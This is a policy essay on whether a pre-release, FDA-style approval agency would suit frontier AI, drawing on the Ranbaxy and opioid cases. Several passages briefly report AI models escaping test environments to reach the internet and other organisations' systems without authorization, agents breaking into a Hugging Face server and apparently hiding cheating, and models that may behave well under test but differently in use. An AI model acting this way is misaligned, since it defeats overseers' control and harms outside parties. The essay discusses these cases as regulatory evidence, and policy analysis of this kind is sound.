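# Designing a regulator for AI risks we do not yet understand: strict approval or flexible oversight

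## What an FDA-style AI regulator would be, and why unanticipated risks are the hard case

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the trial results and approved the drug. General-purpose AI models need no such approval, so the developer, the company that trains a model, decides when to release it. Many people want to change that for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which the AI Now Institute began at the start of 2023, describes growing calls at that time for government scrutiny before release. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked a congressional hearing that year for an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI", and *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists Microsoft among those who have proposed some form of licensing. The FDA does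 approve some AI with narrower uses. By May 2024 it had authorized more than 800 medical devices that use machine learning, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for approving frontier models.

One objection to copying the FDA is that it guards strictly against the drug risks it anticipates but copes badly with those it doesn't, as it did with a whistleblower's warning about the drug maker Ranbaxy and with the opioid epidemic. Because nobody understands AI risk well, the argument goes, a similar agency would be highly restrictive about some AI risks and bureaucratic and ineffective about the others.

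The argument that an approval agency would suit AI badly has three premises: AI risk is poorly understood, such an agency is strict about the risks on its list, and it reacts badly to risks that are not on it. Few people would dispute the first, and strictness about listed risks is close to the purpose of an approval agency. The third premise, a claim about how organizations behave, is the most open to doubt. The FDA's history is relevant but doesn't settle the matter, because a slow response might come from the power to refuse products or from something peculiar to the FDA. The conclusion also depends on how the agency compares with the alternatives. An agency that is slow about unlisted dangers could still be better than a system of lawsuits or voluntary promises that is just as slow about them and less strict about the listed ones.

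### A test joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product before taking a further step, such as releasing it, and then uses the data to decide whether the firm may take that step. An approval agency is a regulator with the power to do both. A drug company, for example, tests a molecule on animals, then checks it for basic toxicity in healthy people (Phase I), then studies its safety and efficacy in patients (Phases II and III). The company sends the results to the agency in an enormous dossier, and the agency approves or rejects the drug.

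The two powers strengthen each other. Because the company needs approval, the agency can dictate how to run the tests and check that the company complied. The agency usually sets a higher bar for launch than the company would set for itself, so the company does more testing. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the system's cost comes from those experiments, and little from the decision. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, partly because of patents, so they expect to apply again and have reason to keep the regulator's good opinion. AI developers release new models every few months, so they would presumably feel this incentive at least as strongly.

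Other kinds of regulation use one of these powers or neither. A disclosure rule requires a developer to report what it knows. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of certain powerful models to give the government their test results, but permission did not depend on those results. Under an inspection regime, officials examine what a company is doing and can order changes, while the company keeps operating without waiting for approval. US banks are inspected this way, and as of May 2022 government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners. The inspector can also be an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. Liability applies after harm has been done, when a court makes the developer pay for it. American law imposes liability for speech such as fraud or defamation afterwards instead of requiring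 approval beforehand. Daniel Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, uses that comparison to argue against the FDA analogy, saying that a model is more like a publication than a pill.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, also evaluates models, but it does so under voluntary agreements with developers and has no power to block a model. Castro would increase the center's funding and keep the evaluations voluntary. But Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that the center is too close to the industry to be independent.

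A regulator can combine these instruments, and drug companies face all of them at once. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect medicines already on sale and remove them, but the FDA had no veto over drugs until review before sale was introduced in the 1930s. Congress added the requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962.

The FDA also has powers after it approves a drug. It can require further trials, collect reports of adverse events, change the drug's label or take the drug off the market. The counterparts for AI would be incident reports, which notify an authority that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm, and the power to suspend, which is the legal authority to halt a model already released or in use. A harm that no test looked for will often appear only in use, so the objection about unlisted dangers is largely an objection to how well these post-approval powers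 work. The FDA's record on drugs gives that objection some support. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

### Three degrees of ignorance

"Poorly understood" covers several conditions, and an approval agency handles some of them much better than others.

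The easiest is a harm with a known probability. Liver damage is the standard case for drugs. Researchers have studied it for decades and know how to measure it, what it leads to and what it costs the patient. In theory an infinite number of things could go wrong with a new molecule, but in practice regulators know where to look for most of them. AI has some risks of this kind. A tester who wants to know how often a model gives out instructions for a particular crime can put the same request to it a thousand times and count. (The count is good for that request, of course, and says less about the wordings that real users will think of.)

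The next category is what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who described it in 1921. Regulators can list the possible harms but cannot put probabilities on them. One example is the use of an AI model to help make a biological weapon. Nearly everyone lists this as a risk, but there is no series of past cases from which to estimate how often it would happen, and nobody knows how many people would try or how much a model would help them.

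An unanticipated risk is a harm that no rule or test names when someone judges the product. (An anticipated risk is one that the regulator's rules or tests do name, whether or not anyone can put a number on it.) AI developers reported a plausible example in 2026. Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models got from a testing environment onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Researchers had imagined such escapes long before, but a risk is still unanticipated in this sense if the regulator's rules and tests leave it out. An agency that had designed its rules and tests around what customers might do with a released model would have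 missed the damage a model can do during the tests meant to clear it. By late September, the largest American developers had signed a document that named this risk and committed them to preventing it.

Some arithmetic shows why the differences matter to an agency that has to say yes or no. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model, and let each listed harm have a probability p and a cost H. A sensible agency approves when

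B > p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + …

with one term for every harm on the list. Take invented numbers: a benefit of 100 and a single harm that would cost 5,000. If the harm has a 1% chance, the expected loss is 50 and the agency should approve. At 3% the expected loss is 150 and it should refuse. Under Knightian uncertainty the agency cannot say whether the chance is nearer 1% or 3%, so the sum gives no answer and the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. This is uncomfortable, but at least the agency knows it is in trouble. An unanticipated risk is a term missing from the right-hand side. The sum still produces an answer, and the answer looks as solid as any other. Spending more on measuring the listed harms improves the p's already in the formula and leaves the gap where it was.

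Carpenter and Ezell regard this mismatch as perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI. Approval regulation developed around large samples and well-defined risks, but AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk. They borrow the term "Lucretius problem" from the writer Nassim Taleb for the habit of assuming that the worst harm on record is the worst that can happen. They allow that the obstacle may not be permanent, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop alongside pharmacology and statistics. They add that AI's rewards are as hard to imagine as its dangers, so B may also be missing terms.

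### Two errors, and two separate choices

An approval agency can wrongly approve a product that does more harm than good, or wrongly block or delay one that would do more good than harm. For AI, the delays may do more harm than the outright refusals. Castro observes that a generation of AI models often lasts months, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft.

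With a fixed amount of information, raising the bar for approval means fewer wrongful approvals and more wrongful refusals. For anticipated risks, the problem is mostly where to set the bar. Moving the bar is not enough to handle unanticipated risks. An agency may hold back a useful model over a listed danger that turns out to be slight, and in the same month approve another that does well on every test and then causes a kind of harm no test covered. A higher bar on the listed harms would have prevented neither error. Strictness can still protect the public from unlisted harms by accident, since a model held back for a listed reason cannot cause them in the meantime.

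A mistaken approval is also harder to undo than a mistaken refusal, which a regulator can reverse a month later. This is especially true of AI, because sellers can take a failed drug off the shelf, but thieves can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and developers sometimes publish them. Carpenter and Ezell raise this as an objection to learning by trial and error, since the worst outcomes might be hard to reverse.

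Whether developers need permission to release an AI system and how easily the rules can change are separate decisions, though people often treat them as a single choice between restrictive and flexible regulation. The FDA requires permission, yet it has changed what it accepts as evidence. It now approves many drugs on stand-in measures such as tumor growth, where it might once have waited for data on survival (whether that was wise is still disputed). *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill before Congress, the Ban Superintelligence Act, that would go further. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, and its secretary could redefine "advanced" as the technology changed, making the system both highly restrictive and very flexible. A disclosure law, by contrast,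 could leave every developer free to release but specify which test results they must report. If no one had the power to add to that list, the law would be useless against a new danger until the legislature amended it.

So the worry about unanticipated risks is primarily about rules that do not change. It counts against requiring permission only if the power to refuse permission tends to make rules rigid. It might, because companies that spend heavily to meet a published standard will want it to stay the same, and they can fairly expect to know in advance what the agency will require.

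Critics of the present American arrangements say that flexibility also has drawbacks. The government's voluntary scheme for testing models is extremely flexible, and in August 2026 the White House had no plans even to publish the framework, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that this is worse than an FDA. Londoño dislikes formal approval and expects it to lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. But Londoño argues that a formal agency would at least have to decide on technical grounds and give companies some predictability, while under the present scheme no one knows what makes a model too dangerous to release or safe enough.

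### Where the United States stands in December 2026

No American agency has general authority to approve or refuse a frontier model before release. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that future AI systems with dangerous capabilities should be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was much milder. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and it expressly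 disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Londoño calls the result licensing in disguise, because the administration soon afterwards used export controls in a way that led Anthropic to shut down two models. On September 29, Trump and executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, external auditors and board-level oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They take control in January 2027, but they will still face Trump's veto and,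 for most bills, a 60-vote threshold in the Senate, and they disagree among themselves about licensing, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. In early December, the leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reports, but there was no consensus on which would make it into a final bill, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

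## The case against an approval agency: it guards against the risks on its list

The argument against an approval agency applies to any organization whose main work is approving or rejecting applications, even if its officials are diligent and honest.

An agency that can refuse a product must give the applicant a reason. It therefore has to decide beforehand what the applicant must show, and it can write tests only for harms that somebody has thought of. Londoño sees predictability in such an agency, but the drawback is that the agency leaves any risk it has no test for out of its decision. For AI, the list of risks is still short. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), rules for frontier models generally address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, mass persuasion and loss of control of the AI. Red-teaming, in which testers attack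 a model to expose its flaws, could in principle reveal new risks, but Carpenter and Ezell think it leans toward scenarios that people have already imagined, as did the financial stress tests that regulators ran before 2008.

The agency then hires people who can read the test results, and gives them forms to fill in and deadlines to meet. Dealing with a warning that arrives outside the application process, such as an email from a stranger, may be nobody's job, and whoever picks it up has a pile of applications waiting. Meanwhile, the agency keeps issuing approvals. Doctors, buyers and other regulators take an approval to mean that somebody has checked, so they check less carefully themselves. If that effect is large enough, approval could leave the public worse protected against an unanticipated risk than no approval at all.

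Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, makes this last point about AI, warning that government certification would give "at most a false sense of security". Lyons argues that a drug's risks are bounded and measurable because its chemistry is fixed, whereas a model's behavior results from billions of parameters acting on a nearly infinite range of inputs. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, also doubts that requiring safety tests before release would work, because the risks are so broad, people can use models in so many ways and the technology moves so fast.

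Lyons's example is weaker than the argument. It is hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, which developers can neither predict nor eliminate. But everyone knows about hallucination, and testers can count it, as they can liver damage, so an agency could decide what rate to tolerate. (Lyons also objects to the cost and the lost innovation, as does *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, but those complaints would stand even if an agency foresaw every danger.)

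Supporters of approval dispute the idea that an agency would work from a fixed list of risks. According to the AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?*, the FDA pushes companies to develop measures suited to their own products and to show their work, rather than giving them a set standard to meet. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) goes further and predicts that an AI approval scheme would have an agility that earlier schemes lacked, since Congress could leave the detailed rules to the agency. The AI Now point deserves more weight because it describes what the FDA already does, while the prediction concerns a law nobody has passed. Still, a company that designs its own tests can only test for harms it has thought of, and it has little reason to look for one that would get its application rejected.

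### Ranbaxy: false data and a slow response

Ranbaxy was an Indian maker of generic drugs, which are copies of brand-name medicines. A generic company doesn't repeat the original clinical trials, but it has to show the FDA that its copy acts in the body as the original does and that it can manufacture the drug reliably. In *Dirty medicine*, Eban (2013) reconstructed what went wrong at Ranbaxy from FDA files, interviews and more than 1,000 confidential company documents.

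In August 2004 Ranbaxy's head of research learned that the World Health Organization had found identical results for different patients in tests of the company's AIDS drugs. He asked Dinesh Thakur, an engineer who ran the company's research information, to find out how widespread the problem was. Later that year the head of research told a committee of the board that the company had fabricated some of the data behind more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested eight of the 163 products that Brazil had approved since 2000. Former employees said that, for its American applications, the company had also tested small laboratory batches and presented them as much larger ones, and had sometimes tested the brand-name drug in place of its own copy. The head of research resigned within two days of the board meeting, and Thakur left in April 2005.

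That August, Thakur emailed regulators in several countries under a false name and got no reply. He then wrote to the FDA's commissioner, and the official in charge of investigations and preapproval compliance arranged a call. Ten days after the call, the FDA announced that it had approved a Ranbaxy AIDS drug for children. The official told Thakur that the approval came before his warning and that only proof of fraud could reverse it.

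The FDA took Thakur seriously. In October 2005 the official's division asked for urgent inspections of Ranbaxy's plants. But the agency gave the company almost three months' notice, as was normal for a foreign inspection, and in January Thakur reported that senior managers were camped at the plants producing documents. Inspectors reached the plant at Paonta Sahib in February 2006 and stayed five days. They had passed the same plant in December 2004, but this time they knew where to look, and they found that staff routinely threw away raw data and left patients' complaints uninvestigated. Four months later the FDA stopped considering new applications from that plant, but it left the existing drugs on sale and went on considering applications from other sites. Ranbaxy won six new approvals in the first nine months after Thakur's warning.

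Federal agents searched Ranbaxy's American headquarters in February 2007. In September 2008, with Congress investigating the FDA's inaction, the agency blocked imports of 30 Ranbaxy products, 11 of which it had approved after Thakur first made contact. It did not recall the same products from American pharmacies. In February 2009 it invoked a rarely used policy that made the company prove that its Paonta Sahib data was truthful before winning any approval. In November 2011 the FDA let Ranbaxy sell the first generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug that tens of millions of Americans took, after the company moved the planned production to an American factory. The generic brought in $600 million in six months. In May 2013, nearly eight years after the warning, Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven criminal counts, including selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud, and agreed to pay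 $500 million.

An FDA spokesperson told Eban that the agency had acted appropriately on the evidence it had and within its authority, and that it must judge each application on the factory involved. This defence has some merit, because a regulator that stopped a company's sales on one former employee's word would soon receive many more such accusations. The agent handling the case also worried about losing in court on a technicality. The commissioner told Congress that the drugs stayed on sale because the samples had met specifications. That explanation is harder to defend, because the FDA's own tests had shown that Ranbaxy's acne drug degraded long before its expiry date.

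Fraud was already on the FDA's list of dangers. In the late 1980s investigators caught several generic companies inventing data and bribing FDA officials, and the agency responded by requiring three large trial batches, an inspection and independent testing before approval. Thakur's warning also reached the right official within weeks. The case does support the argument when it comes to deadlines. In the spring of 2006 the same official wrote to Thakur that the agency was under heavy pressure to approve Ranbaxy's copy of another cholesterol drug, because the exclusive rights to it ran out that Thursday. The FDA had no such deadline for dealing with the suspicion of fraud. It also presumed that a company's data were honest until somebody proved otherwise, and it had few chances to find out, as regulators inspected only 11% of foreign drug plants in 2009, compared with 40% of domestic ones.

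The power to refuse approval was probably not to blame for all this. The freeze on new applications was the measure that hurt Ranbaxy. Its chief executive went to FDA headquarters in November 2006 to plead for the freeze to be lifted, and the agency refused. The FDA had much less power over drugs already on sale. A Ranbaxy official also told Thakur that the company took its greatest liberties in the countries where regulation was weakest.

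### OxyContin: a wrong belief about a known danger

OxyContin is a slow-release tablet of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, which the FDA approved on December 12, 1995. Officials believed at the time that people would be less inclined to abuse it, because the body would absorb the drug slowly and there would be no immediate rush. This account comes from Brillient's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023), which the FDA commissioned and five academics at Ohio State University wrote. The original label carried the same belief, though no trial had tested it. The approval rested on one adequate trial, which lasted two weeks and enrolled osteoarthritis patients, according to Kolodny (2020), in *How FDA Failures Contributed to the Opioid Crisis*. (Kolodny, a physician, has served as an expert witness for states and counties suing opioid makers.)

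Users could defeat the slow release by crushing the tablet. The label carried a routine warning that crushing would release a dangerous amount at once, and Congress's auditors later suggested that this had inadvertently shown people how to misuse the drug. The maker, Purdue Pharma, promoted the drug to family doctors for ordinary long-lasting pain and played down the risk of addiction. Sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to more than $1 billion in 2000. The number of people who admitted to using OxyContin non-medically rose from about 400,000 in 1999 to 2.8 million in 2003.

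In 2001 the FDA added warnings about abuse to the label and changed the pain it covered from pain lasting "more than a few days" to pain that needed round-the-clock treatment for an extended period. Officials thought they had narrowed the drug's use. Internal documents that came out in litigation show that Purdue thought the change had broadened it, because the new wording took in anyone with persistent moderate to severe pain. In 2002 the FDA asked ten outside experts whether to narrow the wording to rule out marketing for common chronic pain. The people at that meeting could already foresee the harm, but the experts advised against the change. Eight of the ten had financial ties to drug companies, as Kolodny points out.

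In 2010 the FDA approved a tablet that was harder to crush and ordered Purdue to study whether it reduced misuse. In 2013, with the long-term effects still unclear, the FDA allowed Purdue to label the tablet as abuse-deterrent. Purdue delivered the last of the required studies in September 2019. A year later, the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 7 that the new tablet had reduced snorting and injecting. But they found no convincing evidence that it had reduced overall misuse (26 to 2) or overdoses (26 to 1). Some studies suggest that users had switched to heroin, though FDA researchers found no sign of this. The advisers also discussed doctors who took "abuse-deterrent" to mean that the pills were safe and would prevent addiction. This misunderstanding is better evidence for the false sense of security than anything in Lyons's article.

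A drug trial measures harm only to the people in the trial, not to a relative who finds the bottle or a stranger who buys the pills. In 2018, Zettler, Riley and Kesselheim wrote in *Implementing a Public Health Perspective in FDA Drug Regulation* that people often understand the FDA's approval decision as a narrow weighing of the benefits and risks in the trials, which would leave out such harm, but they argued that the law already allowed a broader view. (Zettler later co-wrote the external review.) The agency took the narrower view when it considered Zohydro ER, another slow-release opioid. Its advisers voted 11 to 2 against the drug in December 2012 because they feared abuse, though they agreed that the maker had met the standards for safety and efficacy. The FDA approved it anyway, reasoning that the benefits outweighed the risks for patients whose doctors prescribed it carefully. In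 2018 Congress confirmed that the agency may consider misuse and abuse when it judges a drug of this kind. The FDA believes it still lacks the authority to require a new opioid to be safer than those already on sale.

The external review is less critical of the FDA than Kolodny is. It found that the agency had long considered the public health effects of opioids in some ways, and had done so more fully as the evidence grew. Until 2007 the agency could ask a company to run a risk-management program but could not require one. Research before approval is unlikely to uncover all of a drug's risks, however much is done. The agency also had to consider people in pain, since about a fifth of Americans had chronic pain in 2019. The review credited the FDA with clear progress on the reforms recommended in 2017 by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, but found that it had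 apparently not carried out one of the main ones, a review of every approved opioid, perhaps for lack of resources.

### Whether the cases show blindness

The Ranbaxy and OxyContin cases both involved known kinds of harm. People already knew that drug companies could lie, and doctors had published on opioid addiction since at least the 1950s. The FDA dealt badly with conduct outside the application file, such as how a company produced its data, how it sold the drug and what people did with the tablets. It had also put a false belief about a listed danger into the file and been slow to correct it.

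A less famous painkiller supports the original argument better. In December 2011 the FDA approved a crush-resistant version of Opana ER, having first turned it down partly because people could still cut up the tablets and inject them. The agency had therefore anticipated injection, but not its consequences. People who had snorted the old tablets began injecting the new ones. The drug was expensive, wore off quickly and took a lot of liquid to dissolve, so they shared equipment, and outbreaks of HIV and hepatitis C followed. State and local health agencies noticed the pattern, and by 2015 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had linked the outbreaks to the drug. The FDA consulted its advisers in March 2017 and asked the maker to withdraw the drug that June, the first time it had moved to take an opioid painkiller off the market because of the consequences of abuse. A feature meant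 to reduce one harm had caused another, in people whom no trial had studied, and the FDA, which had the power to act, took about two years to do so. The external reviewers think that clearer rules for weighing public health effects might have made it quicker.

Critics picked these three failures out of a long record. A fair assessment would also have to include successes, such as the FDA keeping thalidomide off the American market before doctors had connected it with birth defects. The cases also lack a comparison, because no regulator without a veto faced the same companies at the same time.

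The remaining charge is narrower than the original, but it may matter more for AI, where so much depends on what people do with a model after its release. It also requires different remedies, all of which an approval agency could have. Better tests would not have exposed Ranbaxy, since the company was faking the tests, but unannounced inspections and a power to suspend sales on strong suspicion would have helped. A legal duty to count harm to bystanders would have changed the decision on Zohydro ER, or at least made it harder to defend.

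### What drug approval depends on

Even a faultless FDA might be a poor model for regulating AI, because approval suits drugs unusually well. Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that let approval work for drugs and ask which of them hold for frontier models.

One condition is a product that the regulator can identify. Patients take the same molecule during a drug trial and afterwards, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of people. When Purdue wanted to change its tablet, it had to go back to the agency. A model is harder to identify because developers and customers can change what it is able to do, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or by embedding it in software that lets it use tools. Carpenter and Ezell see no settled answer to when a modified model becomes a new one that needs its own approval. If somebody reports a harm from one version, the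 regulator also has to work out which other versions share the fault. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* describes a related weakness in existing rules, which are based on the assumption that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, the very large first stage of training. The rules would lose much of their force if developers found other ways to produce those abilities.

The regulator also needs harms that it can measure, and this is the requirement that frontier models are furthest from meeting. Two years after Carpenter and Ezell wrote, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unsolved how to define an acceptable level of risk in a way that connects to actual harms, and how to decide on a release when uncertainty is high and many of the effects are hard to measure. Carpenter and Ezell add that training may teach a model to behave well under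 test and differently in use, a problem that drugs do not pose. They also warn that being able to imagine a model ending the world does not justify the strictest possible rule, and that a regulator that reasons from worst cases should also consider how people would respond to them.

The regulator also has to be able to see the testing. A drug company must register a new drug with the FDA before trying it on people, and hospitals, funders and statisticians all know that the trial is happening. Carpenter and Ezell call drug testing highly observable, though they are describing new drugs and acknowledge that companies leave many trials unreported. Ranbaxy is an awkward case for them, because the FDA could see that an application contained results but not that nobody had properly run the tests. AI developers record their testing inconsistently and have commercial reasons to keep it private. They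 show outsiders less than drug companies do, and much less than banks, which give their regulators hundreds or even thousands of indicators every quarter. Hatheway writes that independent testers without a relationship with the AI companies often cannot get full access to models and training data. Of the missing conditions, this looks the easiest to supply by law, because Congress could require access.

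An approval agency also works better if nobody can develop the product in secret. Unapproved medicines are difficult to sell on any scale because patients want insurers to pay and doctors need licenses. Koonin thinks AI is at the opposite extreme, and says that from outside, training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks the same as running a weather forecast. Carpenter and Ezell are more hopeful, because frontier training runs are so large that the companies supplying the computing power could notice and report them. A model of the size Koonin describes is well short of the frontier in 2026, so an agency that covered only frontier models would not need to find it. Koonin's point applies more strongly to foreign governments, which no American agency could inspect anyway.

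Frontier models best meet the last condition, a manageable number of companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that because so few firms build them, the government can track development without a huge increase in its capacity. Carpenter and Ezell broadly agree that the number is manageable now but are less sure it will stay that way. Cheaper training could bring in smaller developers with no staff to handle a regulator's demands, and the businesses that deploy models are often not the ones that train them. Drug approval also relies on institutions outside the FDA. Doctors decide who gets a prescription and courts punish malpractice, while an AI model usually reaches its user with no licensed professional in between.

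Carpenter and Ezell insist that none of this is an "impossibility result", because the law created several of the conditions that now make drugs easy to regulate. "Investigational new drug" is a legal category, and regulators often require companies to set up the compliance departments that supply them with information. Registration and reporting rules could create similar conditions for AI. Approval systems also do not always drift toward the standards of the laxest country. Europe long had looser drug approval than the United States, but it tightened its rules toward the American standard, and many observers now think Europe is the stricter of the two.

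On that reading, the missing conditions are a reason not to begin with the power to refuse approval. A regulator could start with registration, access for inspectors and incident reports, and gain that power once it had a solid basis for refusing. American drug law developed in roughly that order, though AI systems, unlike the drugs of that time, are growing more capable every few months.

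## The case for requiring approval before release

Supporters of an approval agency would first give it the power to refuse a release, because they doubt that companies will produce good evidence of safety until they need it to sell their products. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, made this case in October 2026 on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. He said a drug company has to do "about $1 billion worth of work" to convince the FDA before it sells a new drug, and called that "the very least we should have for AI", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. The idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators that he had just attended, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview.

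Hinton worries about AI systems that help build better AI systems, and about what AI agents have already done. Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* reports that earlier in 2026, agents working on a task for OpenAI broke into a server belonging to the AI company Hugging Face and appeared to look for ways to hide that they had cheated. Hinton also thinks regulators may be unable to correct the worst mistakes afterwards. With AI, "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance", he told the Guardian, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*.

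### How a drug wins approval

A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send the FDA an "investigational new drug" application, with its animal results, its manufacturing methods and a plan for the first trial. The agency has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, and an independent ethics board agrees, the trial can begin.

Phase I usually involves 20 to 100 people and shows what doses they can tolerate. Phase II tests the drug on up to several hundred people with the disease. Phase III typically enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients and assigns them at random to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo or an existing treatment. The company and the agency agree on the end points, the outcomes that will decide whether the drug worked. A phase can last from a few months to four years. The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs move from Phase I to Phase II, and about a third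 of those in Phase II move on to Phase III.

A drug trial can reveal a harm that nobody predicted, provided that the harm is common enough, appears soon enough and affects the kind of people who enrolled. Under FDA rules, an adverse event is any untoward medical occurrence in a person taking the drug, whether or not anyone blames the drug for it. Because the trial has a comparison group, a statistician can check whether heart attacks, rashes or anything else were more common among people who took the drug. If a reaction is serious and unexpected, and the drug may have caused it, the company must tell the FDA within 15 days, or within seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening.

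The company then applies for permission to sell the drug. FDA reviewers usually take six to ten months, during which they can reanalyze the data, inspect factories and trial sites, and consult outside advisers. They weigh the drug's benefits against its risks for the use described on its label, and either approve it or send the company a list of deficiencies. Since 1938 the law has also let the FDA refuse a drug because it has "insufficient information to determine whether such drug is safe". This clause matters to the argument about unanticipated risks because it lets the agency refuse a drug without identifying a specific harm.

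After approval, the company must keep reporting to the FDA, and it has 15 days to report any serious reaction that the label does not mention. Doctors send in reports voluntarily, and the FDA searches electronic health records for patterns. But the AI Now Institute finds that the agency's power to act and its record of acting successfully both drop significantly once a drug is on sale. *Certified Safe* argues instead that any regulator able to order a recall effectively controls the original release. The Ranbaxy case, in which the FDA froze new applications but left existing drugs in pharmacies, suggests that AI Now is closer to the truth.

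### Moving the checkpoints to AI

*Certified Safe* contains the more detailed plan for AI. It imagines a Federal AI Administration, perhaps inside the Department of Energy, that would oversee any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The plan borrows mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, but its checkpoints correspond roughly to those for drugs:

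| Drug approval | Counterpart in *Certified Safe* |
|---|---|
| Permission to test on people | Permission to train the model, after the agency checks the developer's forecasts, safety measures and security |
| Agreed end points | A "certification basis", the list of requirements for that model, which the agency writes with the developer during training |
| Phases I to III | Tests at intervals during training, then a planned set of experiments on the finished model |
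| Review of the application | The agency examines the developer's evidence, with full access to the model, and repeats a sample of the experiments |
| The approved label | A "deployment card" stating where and how the developer may release the model |
| Reports, inspections and withdrawal | Repeated testing, incident reports and inspections, with power to suspend or revoke the certificate |

Under this plan, the developer would have to show its safety measures to the agency before training began. This earlier check addresses a gap in Hinton's version, which would come too late to prevent an incident during testing like the one at Hugging Face.

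The forecasts are the most original part. Before training, the developer must predict how well the model will perform at each stage, within a stated margin, and explain why. If the model does better than predicted, the developer has to revise its forecasts, and the agency can demand tighter security or pause the training. It might do so if a model a third of the way through training already matched the best in the world and was still improving fast. The agency could justify a pause by the failed forecast alone, without naming a feared harm, because the failure would show that the developer did not understand what it was building. This could catch some unanticipated risks, but only those that come with a surprising test score. A model could match every forecast and still have developed a dangerous behavior that no test measured.

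The plan also lets the regulator add requirements for each new product. When an aircraft has an unusual feature, the FAA writes "special conditions" for it, and the Airbus A380 had 32. For AI, the equivalent might be an extra rule for a model found during training to be able to use the internet by itself. Special conditions help only if officials understand the new feature. The FAA wrote some for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, but it grounded the aircraft in January 2013 after batteries overheated on two of them.

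*Certified Safe* supports its choice of model by noting that American commercial aviation had only two fatalities between 2010 and 2024. That count excludes the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the agency. An AI developer could also cheat by getting one model approved and releasing another, much as Ranbaxy tested the brand-name drug in place of its own copy. *Certified Safe* considers this one of the hardest problems and proposes remedies that include protecting whistleblowers.

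The 10²⁶ threshold is another weak point, because it determines whether anyone examines a model. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the capabilities the threshold implied in 2024 would fall from more than $150 million to $1 million by 2028, and to less than $100,000 before 2030. The agency would then have to choose between inspecting many small developers and letting capable models through unexamined.

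The AI Now Institute is more cautious and does not say whether the United States should have a new agency. It thinks FDA-style rules best suit finished applications, such as a system for a particular medical or hiring decision, because a regulator can ask whether the product does its job. It describes identifying every possible harm from the underlying general-purpose models beforehand as potentially intractable, and so accepts much of the objection to using the FDA as a model for regulating frontier AI. It would at least require developers to document those models and their training data, and it suggests that regulators look to how financial supervisors handle systemic risk.

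AI Now's main addition is a requirement to show benefit. Just as a drug must be both effective and safe enough, AI developers would have to explain what problem a system solves and show that it solves it. AI Now also distinguishes the people who use an AI system from the people it is used on. An employer may be happy with software that unfairly rejects good applicants, so measuring customer satisfaction would miss the harm.

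### How approval might stop a harm that nobody has named

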